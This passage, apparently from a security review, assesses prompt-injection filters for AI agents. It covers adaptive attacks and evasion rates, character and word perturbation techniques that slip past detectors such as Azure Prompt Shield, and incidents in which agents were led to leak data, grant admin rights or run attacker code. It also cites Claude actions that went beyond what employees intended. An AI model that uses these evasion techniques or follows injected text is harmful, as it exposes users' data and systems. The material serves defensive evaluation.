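On newer models, the attack succeeded less often. With PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 10.5% of cases on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's rate without a filter was only 1.8%, so PIGuard had few successful attacks to prevent. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, AutoDojo still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard. These results come from single runs without error bars, and Ma and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from small differences.

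On AgentDyn, the benchmark where agents must follow some outside instructions, AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, from 6.6% to 14.8%, and against the Protect AI detector, from 8.2% to 19.1%. The second result matters little in practice, because an agent with that detector completed only 1.7% of its tasks.

A vendor could train its filter on the injections that AutoDojo finds, which Ma and colleagues consider worthwhile, but the attacker can then run the same loop against the retrained filter.

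### Altered characters and words

Neither test above covered Azure Prompt Shield, the family of Microsoft classifiers behind Foundry's default check and MuleSoft's policy. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, April 2025) tested it alongside five open models that anyone can download. It was the only hosted service among the six detectors.

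The test altered 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks in two ways. Twelve techniques changed characters, for example by adding accents, swapping letters for lookalikes or hiding text in characters that don't show on screen. Eight others changed words, using synonyms and deliberate misspellings. These word-level techniques first ranked words by their influence on the detector, then changed the most influential ones and checked the result.

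The table shows the average share of altered texts that each detector classified as harmless.

| Detector | Altered characters: injections | Altered characters: jailbreaks | Altered words: injections | Altered words: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% | 63% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard (original version) | 70% | 73% | 3% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% | 95% | 24% |
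| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | not tested | 68% | not tested |
| Vijil | 88% | 92% | 15% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard | not tested | 73% | not tested | 65% |

Hiding text behind an emoji was the most effective character technique and got past the detectors every time. Deleting characters at random was the least effective, getting 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks past them.

The second version of Protect AI's detector coped fairly well with altered characters but badly with altered words, while Prompt Guard did the opposite. Running both may not be enough, because Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several filters used together.

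These false negative rates measure how often the classifier missed the altered text, not how often an agent would have acted on it. Stripping invisible characters before the classifier scores the text would probably defeat some of the techniques.

The eight methods of altering words all had evasion rates between 61% and 70% for injections against Azure Prompt Shield. Under the study's definition, a text counts as an evasion if the detector passes the altered version, whether or not it would have caught the original. Such similar rates suggest that Azure Prompt Shield may have missed many of these injections even in their original form.

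Azure's service returns only a verdict, so an attacker can't see how close a text came to passing. Hackett and colleagues partly got around this by using the second version of Protect AI's filter to choose which words to change, then sending the altered text to Azure. This raised the evasion rate on injections for seven of the eight methods, by at most about ten percentage points.

Later studies by Nasr and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues tested attacks on newer versions of two of these filters, Prompt Guard 2 and the second version of the Protect AI detector. Neither study used the same alterations as the earlier one, so they don't show whether Prompt Guard 2 handles strange characters any better. They also didn't test Azure Prompt Shield. All the vendors learned about the techniques before the earlier study was published, and Microsoft can update a hosted service at any time, so the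 2025 rates may not describe the service that Foundry runs now.

### PromptArmor's claim

PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose model to find and delete injected text, had the best results on fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues say it also withstands adaptive ones. They tested it with AgentVigil, an automated attack that repeatedly rewords the text around an attacker's goal, guided by how often each version succeeds and on how many tasks.

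In the first test, AgentVigil searched for attack wordings that worked against an agent with no filter. An attacker's goal counted as achieved if any of the five best wordings worked. These wordings succeeded in 70% of cases without a filter and in none with PromptArmor. In the second test, AgentVigil ran against the agent protected by PromptArmor, so it could adapt to the filter. The five best wordings from that search succeeded in 0.34% of cases.

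That is far below any filter's rate in the other two studies, but the attacker was weaker. Even after the researchers removed PromptArmor, the wordings from the second search succeeded in only 37% of cases, about half the rate of those from the first. PromptArmor had probably blocked so many attempts that AgentVigil had few successes to learn from. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their program a score out of ten for each failure, so it could distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

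Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier automated attacks, including AgentVigil, and gave each the same number of runs. Against DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded in 5.7% of cases and AutoDojo in 33.4%. A filter can therefore look safe when tested with AgentVigil but fail against a better attack. The comparison is a little unfair to AgentVigil, because it had fewer runs than its developers used.

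DataFilter and PromptArmor both use a language model to find and remove injections, but DataFilter had already missed some fixed attacks that PromptArmor would probably have caught. Neither Nasr's group nor Ma's tested PromptArmor. Its 0.34% result is good evidence that it resists a general-purpose attack tool with limited feedback. It is still unclear whether PromptArmor would resist an attacker who studied the guard model and wrote text to mislead it.

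### How much access a real attacker has

Someone who emails a stranger's assistant can't see the filter's score or send 800 versions of the same message unnoticed. On this view, the highest success rates apply to a rare kind of attacker. Ma and colleagues make a version of this criticism, saying that the October 2025 results show whether a defence can be broken in principle, while AutoDojo gives a more practical assessment.

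Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a strong attacker. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once someone learns how it works. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. Assuming a strong attacker is a reasonable way to test a claim that a filter is secure, but a developer who wants to know how much a default filter reduces everyday risk also needs to know how hard the attack is to carry out.

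The tests differ considerably in what they gave the attacker.

| Test | What the attacker learned from each try | Number of tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search program | The filter's score and verdict, and the agent's output | Up to 800 per case | 71% to 94% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Nasr and colleagues, competition | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack worked | Varied by participant | At least one success in every challenge |
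| Ma and colleagues | How many times the injection succeeded | Six rounds, each on several user requests | 15% to 49% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, depending on the filter |
| Shi and colleagues | Success rate and the range of tasks affected | Not reported | 0.34% of cases with PromptArmor |
| Hackett and colleagues, altered characters | Nothing | One per technique | 20% to 88% of injections evaded the detector |
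| Hackett and colleagues, altered words | The detector's confidence score, or only its verdict for Azure | No limit on queries | 3% to 95% of injections evaded the detector |

Attackers can get past a filter without seeing its scores. AutoDojo had a 28.0% success rate against PIGuard without them, and the participants in the competition also beat the filters without them. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because it was optimizing mainly to get past the filter and produced injections too mild to influence the agent. A better program might use the scores well. Nasr and colleagues don't report results for their search without scores, so it is unclear how much the scores helped there.

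The number of tries matters more on some models than others. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and only 30.8% after twelve. Resistant models seem to take more tries to break. AutoDojo's six rounds succeeded in 8.7% of cases on an unprotected GPT-5.4-mini, whereas the 800-try search succeeded in 75% on an unprotected GPT-5 Mini. The two tests used different models and counted success differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that limiting an attacker's tries protects users most when the model already resists simple attacks.

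Attackers can also do better when they know how the defence works. One of the twelve defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program beat MELON in 76% of cases without a description of how it worked, and in 95% after the researchers provided one.

The attacker can also practise before contacting the victim. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or the Protect AI detector, and a paying customer of a platform may be able to query its hosted filter. An attacker could build a similar email assistant, try hundreds of attacks on it in private, and send the victim only the one that worked best.

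This works only if the practice version behaves like the real one. Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on agents without filters and found that injections carried over well to new tasks on the same model, but injections developed on small open models didn't work on GPT-5. Access to the model's internals gave the attacker no advantage. On the open model Qwen3-4B, a method that only sent queries and read the replies succeeded in 45.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for one that used the model's gradients. An attacker who knows which model runs the assistant, and can pay for access to it, therefore has most of what these methods need. They still lack the developer's system prompt and exact set of tools, and none of these filter tests measured how much that would reduce their chances.

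## False alarms on ordinary traffic

On most days nobody attacks the email assistant, so any message the filter flags is a false alarm. If the platform stops the agent whenever the filter flags something, the user doesn't get the morning's summary. How often that happens depends on the filter's false positive rate and on how much the agent reads.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Injection classifiers learn from examples of attacks, and many of those examples share the same few words. A classifier can learn to treat those words as evidence of an attack and flag harmless text that contains them, an error researchers call over-defence. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The Protect AI detector classified the question as an injection because it contained the word "ignore".

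Li and Liu built a test set of such cases, called NotInject, in three steps:

1. They ranked words by how often they appear in known attacks and in ordinary prompts, then picked the words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini, and then three people with security expertise, removed words with no special connection to attacks.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences that contain one, two or three of the remaining words, 113 of each kind. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand.

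All 339 sentences are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. Li and Liu also ran each filter on harmless text and attacks from other benchmarks.

| Filter | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (original version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
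| GPT-4o, prompted as a filter | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |

A filter that passed everything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the first column means little without the last. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier, flagged only one of the 339 sentences but missed most of the attacks. The original Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but also flagged almost three quarters of ordinary harmless text, which would make it unusable on a mailbox. Meta has since replaced it with Prompt Guard 2, which Li and Liu did not test.

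Li and Liu first trained their classifier, PIGuard, on public data, then added attacks in formats such as emails and tables. This cut missed attacks from 30% to 24% but raised false alarms on NotInject from 25% to 36%.

To fix this, Li and Liu gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an injection, so any word it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences with those words and retrained the classifier from scratch with the new sentences included. The false alarm rate on NotInject fell to 13%, and the classifier also missed slightly fewer attacks.

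That improvement may overstate PIGuard's advantage. The same model wrote the 1,000 training sentences and the test sentences from similar prompts, so PIGuard was trained on text much like the test. It did far worse on AgentDyn, where agents must follow some outside instructions. A classifier trained to accept the word "ignore" can still flag a genuine notice telling an agent to fetch a verification code.

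Several newer models rarely flag NotInject sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were zero and 3.5%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. These models screen for unsafe content in general, so some may have low rates for the same reason Llama Guard 3 does.

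The counts behind these rates are small (10.6% is 12 sentences). But the increase with each trigger word is a concern for agents, which often read long documents that can contain many such words.

### What false alarms cost an agent

Nasr and colleagues write that detectors have higher false positive rates than the other defences they attacked. The table they cite for this gives the share of AgentDojo's tasks that each agent completed, not false positive rates, though task completion is arguably closer to what a user cares about. The percentages correspond to the benchmark's 97 user tasks, so they presumably come from runs without an attack.

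Across four agent models, the Protect AI detector reduced task completion by 28 to 39 percentage points, PIGuard by 19 to 35, and Google's Model Armor by 6 to 15. Prompt Guard 2 changed it by at most about 5 points in either direction, which may be noise.

Some detectors modestly resisted the adaptive attack, but Nasr and colleagues doubt they still would if tuned to a false positive rate acceptable in practice. Although PIGuard resisted it best of the four, a developer would probably have to make it flag less traffic before deploying it.

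A filter that judges the agent's actions can also raise false alarms. Ahad and colleagues found that an agent's legitimate use of a tool's data could look like an attack, though they studied research guardrails, not the platforms' default filters.

They also checked how common such reliance is in 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request was the main influence on 75% of the agent's consequential actions when the user supplied the necessary detail, but only 17% when the agent had to look it up. The sample contains only 29 actions, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern isn't limited to artificial cases.

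On Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, the standard threshold flagged 63% of authorised actions and 75% of unauthorised ones when Llama computed the score. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions, catching only 25% with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

AgentWatcher did better when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. In a separate test on 200 inputs, it reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but it also reduced the agent's task completion from 60% to 28%. Part of that drop occurs because the program responds to a flag by cancelling pending tool calls and deleting earlier tool results, so the agent loses information it had already collected.

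In live runs with a third guardrail, AttriGuard, the agent failed to achieve the user's goal whenever AttriGuard wrongly blocked an authorised action, which happened nine times. After 12 of 13 blocked attacks, however, the agent went on to do what the user wanted.

### How common injections are

Users might accept these false alarms if attacks were frequent. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. A plain search for well-known attack phrases returned mostly harmless text, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and check whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

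Many of the remaining injections were pranks, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents off a site. A few tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files on the reader's computer. Google found the injections largely unsophisticated and thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this is evidence of growth but not of how common attacks are. The archive also leaves out most social media and can't include private email.

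Some site owners have added instructions to help AI tools summarise their pages accurately. This text has the form of a prompt injection but does the reader no harm. Whether flagging it is a false alarm depends on what the developer wants to block.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites another study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one per 78,000 addresses. Check Point, a security vendor, also reports that its own products' detection rate for long prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%, while the rate for short prompts stayed broadly stable.

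This is a count of alarms, and Check Point Research doesn't estimate how many were false. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1% of prompts even if nobody attacked. The increase is harder to explain by false alarms, because they could have made up at most around 0.2% of prompts in March. But Check Point also says that prompts had begun to include more web pages, documents and tool outputs. Such text probably triggers more false alarms and carries more attacks.

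### Why most alarms are false

None of these figures gives the share of tool responses that contain an attack, so any calculation has to assume one. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and the filter detects 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million tool responses:

- 100 contain an attack, and the filter flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

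About one in 112 alarms is real. Reviewing all of them at 30 seconds each would take 84 hours.

Better detection would barely help, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would add only ten real alarms to more than 10,000. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help far more, because false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and one alarm in 12 would be real.

The next table repeats the calculation for other attack rates, still with 90% detection. The lowest rate comes from the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses. The highest comes from counting all of Check Point's May detections as real attacks, which almost certainly overstates the rate.

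| Attacks per million tool responses | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 12 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 0.1% | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |

The same filter can therefore be nearly useless on one stream of text and quite informative on another.

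How often a filter interrupts runs matters more to a user than what share of its alarms are real. If an agent reads 50 harmless tool responses in a run and the filter's errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate interrupts 39% of runs. A rate of 0.1% interrupts 4.9%. To interrupt no more than 1% of runs, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

In the lowest false alarm rate that Shi and colleagues measured, PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.07% of clean tool responses, which would interrupt about 3.4% of such runs. They measured this on AgentDojo, where harmless text rarely contains instructions, so the rate on a real mailbox could well be higher.

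In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent. The filter may flag one user's computer security newsletter every morning, while another user never sees an alarm. This clustering lowers the share of runs that the filter interrupts, but it makes the agent nearly useless for the people affected.

### One threshold for every customer

A developer can set a threshold to suit traffic they know, but the vendor of a default-on filter has to choose one before knowing whether the customer is a security firm, a hospital or a shop.

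A security firm's staff email each other about attacks and quote examples, like the articles that filled Google's first search. The filter might flag 5% of their messages and 0.1% of the shop's. At those rates, a run of 50 messages would be interrupted 92% of the time at the firm and 5% of the time at the shop. At the hospital, a blocked message could delay treatment. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

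The best threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is and how common attacks are. If a missed attack does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, blocking a text is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the text is an attack. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

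A classifier's score isn't the probability that a text is an attack, because attacks are far more common in its training data than in real traffic. PIGuard's training data has roughly one attack for every four harmless texts. Even if its scores were perfectly accurate for that mix, in traffic where one text in 10,000 is an attack, a text scoring 0.5 would have only about a one in 2,600 chance of being one. To have a 1% chance, it would need a score of about 0.96. At a company where one text in 100 is an attack, a score of 0.20 would mean the same 1% chance.

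No single default can be right for both companies, even if they agree on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do. A vendor that wants to protect the customers with the most false alarms has to choose a lenient threshold, which leaves everyone else with weaker detection. Prompt Guard 2 behaves as if it had such a threshold, since it disrupted few of the agents' tasks and stopped few attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

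### What developers do about false alarms

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Gavranović (2025) describes an agent that schedules reports. A user turned daily reports on, then off, and then asked for a report on the tenth of each month. Azure's filter blocked the last request as a jailbreak, though the same conversation had gone through at other times. The program added text that the post doesn't show, and one developer's account can't establish how often such errors occur.

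A forum moderator suggested that the filter might have reacted to words such as "enable" and "disable", to the repeating schedule, or to something earlier in the conversation. He advised Gavranović to remove words such as "ignore" and "override" from earlier messages and tool outputs, and to retry blocked requests.

Removing words is risky because it can delete legitimate instructions. For example, an email telling the user to ignore the first invoice would reach the assistant as only a mention of that invoice.

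Retrying is a better idea if the filter's verdicts vary at random. Suppose the filter flags 1% of harmless requests and 90% of attacks, and each verdict is independent. With one retry, the share of harmless requests that stay blocked would fall from 1% to 0.01%, while the share of attacks that get through would rise from 10% to 19%. In practice, a filter that misclassifies a text once will often do so again, so a retry would probably rescue fewer harmless requests and let through fewer additional attacks than these figures suggest.

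Developers can also have the filter annotate or log suspicious text without blocking it, as GitLab does by default. This avoids interruptions but removes most of the protection, unless another part of the program acts on the warning. It is still a good way to start. When attacks are rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so a week of logs gives a fair estimate of the filter's false positive rate on the developer's own traffic.

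If most false alarms come from one source, a developer who controls what the filter scans can exempt that source. This works well for text that outsiders can't write, such as a company's own product manual. But exempting a support inbox because customers' messages keep triggering the filter would remove the scan where a stranger can most easily plant an instruction.

A platform could also send only the flagged text to a more capable model, much as Google used Gemini to sort through its search results. In the example with a million tool responses, the larger model would check about 10,000. It could clear many of the false alarms at a small fraction of the cost of scanning everything, but it would not receive the ten attacks that the first filter missed.

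The simplest response is to switch the filter off, if the platform allows it. With the assumed numbers, for every million tool responses, this would let through 90 more attacks and prevent 9,999 needless interruptions. A developer might reasonably accept that tradeoff if their model already resists most injections or their users approve every consequential action.

None of the vendors' documents or studies cited so far reports how many developers turn their filters off or switch to a weaker setting after repeated false alarms. Platform vendors could probably count this from their own records. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how many agents a default filter still protects a few months after launch.

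## What happened when protections were on in deployed products

Incidents in live products show how a filter performs in the configuration customers use. They don't show how often filters stop attacks, because researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely mention the ones that were blocked. In two well-documented cases from 2025, an injection succeeded even though an injection filter was running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has since been tested much more, with results that at first seem contradictory.

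### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's internal data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question later that led it to retrieve the email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three protections that were on at the time:

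- an injection classifier that scanned incoming content
- a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers
- a browser rule that restricted where Copilot's window could load images from

The attack got past all three protections. The classifier passed the email because it looked like an ordinary business request addressed to its recipient. A filter would struggle with the fifth email in the inbox example for the same reason. The other two protections were fixed rules, and the researchers found a gap in each. A vendor can close such gaps once it knows about them, but a classifier that lets a polite request through is harder to fix because most polite requests are harmless.

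Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 describes what an attacker could have done. Copilot's answer gave no sign of the email's role, so victims would have had little to report, and Microsoft's claim depends on how much it could learn from its own records.

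Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported the problem, and SecurityWeek notes that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's June 11 advisory rated the flaw critical. The changes that Reddy and Gujral describe remove certain links and images from incoming content and add options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. These changes would limit the damage even if another email were worded to get past the classifier.

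### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist agents can read and change records in that software. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, tested these agents with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout. Using an account with few permissions, he planted text that misled an agent working for an administrator. That agent called on a more powerful one, which copied a confidential help-desk ticket to where his account could read it. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights or emailed out the contents of records.

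These were Costello's own tests, and AppOmni reports no victims. It also gives no count of failed attempts, so the tests show that the protection can miss an attack but not how often it does. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Other default settings made the miss more dangerous. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow puts agents in the same team by default and makes each newly published agent available to the others. By default, an agent also runs with the permissions of the user who started the task, not those of whoever wrote the text it reads. So even with the filter on, a customer who kept the default settings could let a harmless agent pass a stranger's instructions to a powerful one.

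ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Its customers had to read the new documentation and change the settings themselves, whereas Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak had reached every customer automatically.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code writes and runs code on a programmer's own computer. It used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, but in auto mode software makes most of those decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Enterprise customers and developers who use Claude through an API or cloud platform still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to extend the default to them. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would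 become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks:

- A probe scans tool responses, such as web pages and files, before they enter the model's context. If a response looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on.
- An action classifier, which is itself a language model, judges proposed tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool responses or anything the agent wrote to explain itself.

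The classifier never receives tool responses, so an attacker can't plant text in them that addresses it directly. A misled agent can't argue with the classifier either.

Auto mode therefore checks the agent's actions as well as its inputs. If the email assistant ran under the same two checks and the probe missed the fifth email, the classifier could still block the call that sends the invoice. It would probably also block the call if the request really came from the accountant and the user had asked the assistant to deal with the mail, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

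Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those inside the project folder. For the rest, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. The longer reasoning also clears some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft from 1.8% to 5.7%.

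A false alarm does less harm here than in Microsoft Foundry, where a flagged tool response stops the agent. Claude receives the refusal and tries another approach, and it goes back to asking the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If each harmless call had an independent 0.4% chance of refusal, about a third of sessions with 100 such calls would have at least one refusal, though many users would never notice.

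Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. None of these cases involved an attacker, but like the invoice case, they depended on what the user had authorised.

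The classifier relies on the user's messages, so it is weaker when those messages contain an attacker's text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic doesn't say that auto mode was on, but it concludes that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user gives the instruction.

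### Auto mode compared with human approval

Microsoft Foundry's default scan adds a check where a developer might otherwise have none. Claude Code's auto mode replaced an existing check by users, so it matters how well they had been reviewing requests. Anthropic's records suggest that they reviewed them poorly, since they approved 97% of the requests Claude Code made. They weren't approving everything automatically, though, because they rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

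Anthropic then ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not why, and they weren't working on their own code. They had less to lose than a programmer at work, so 13.6% may understate how careful people are in practice. The study is also weak evidence about injection, because anyone who read the commands could see they were dangerous. An attacker would try to make the agent's actions look routine.

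Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worried more about injection than about accidents.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's strongest claim about injection comes from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios for indirect injection and kept them from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or fraud. The testers ran each scenario ten times against each of three models in auto mode: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded.

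The testers also ran the attacks with the checks off, and they tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

| Agent and model | Attack success with checks off | Attack success with checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could have prevented two attacks at most. Even if it had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. The Claude results therefore show that the models resisted these attacks, but provide almost no evidence about what auto mode added. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model, because the testers used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards in the companies'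 browser extensions.

The Codex results are evidence that such a check can work, since Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about two thirds. The results are less reliable for comparing Codex with Claude Code now, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

If none of 720 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. That is the largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the largest plausible p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

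But the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, because a model that refuses an injection once will probably refuse it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would have only 72 independent results and the limit would rise to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two limits. Even 4% is low, but both limits apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, which weren't a random sample of the attacks users will meet.

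### An outside researcher's result

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack published in August 2026 by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in agents. The attack led Opus 5 in auto mode to execute his code in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version.

Five runs give only a rough estimate. The table shows which true success rates fit each result at 95% confidence.

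| Result | Success rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 720 independent attempts | Up to 0.4% |
| 0 of 72 independent scenarios | Up to 4% |
| 3 of 5 runs | 15% to 95% |
| 4 of 5 runs | 28% to 99% |

Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger presented these as small samples, not as a general success rate. Luck is still unlikely to explain the difference between the two tests, because 15% is well above 4%.

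Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. By his account, the company described it as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic's announcement had sounded more confident, but it warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

The classifier also blocked commands it should have allowed. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes a few runs in which Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program. Auto mode's action classifier had allowed the program to start, but it blocked the command to end it.

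### Why both results can be true

The two tests used different kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs planted instructions for the model to follow. In Rehberger's attack, as a reader pointed out to Willison, the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. It ran into trouble through its own series of decisions in an environment Rehberger had prepared. Willison now considers this separate from classic prompt injection. The probe had no planted command to find, and each action looked reasonable on its own, which is how the classifier evaluated them. Even if all 72 commissioned scenarios failed every time, that would not show how auto mode would handle this kind of attack.

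Another difference is that Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the reported results, whereas Rehberger designed his for Opus 5 in auto mode. The tests with adaptive attackers showed that a defence can do very well against text written for another system but badly against text written to beat it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 leading models in a public competition and that no model withstood every attempt.

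How well a model resists prompt injection can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1% with safeguards on and 78.6% without them.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on.

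Finally, a benchmark averages results over many attacks, while a security researcher reports one that worked. Rehberger's figures measure how reliable his attack was once he had developed it, not how many other ideas he tried first or how many attackers could have found it.

A programmer whose agent encounters a stock injection on a random web page faces little risk from it, because the situation is much like the commissioned test. Rehberger's result is more relevant to a programmer whose company has attracted a skilled attacker. Before Rehberger published, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, partly because he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks through third-party software packages.

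### What changes when many developers share a filter

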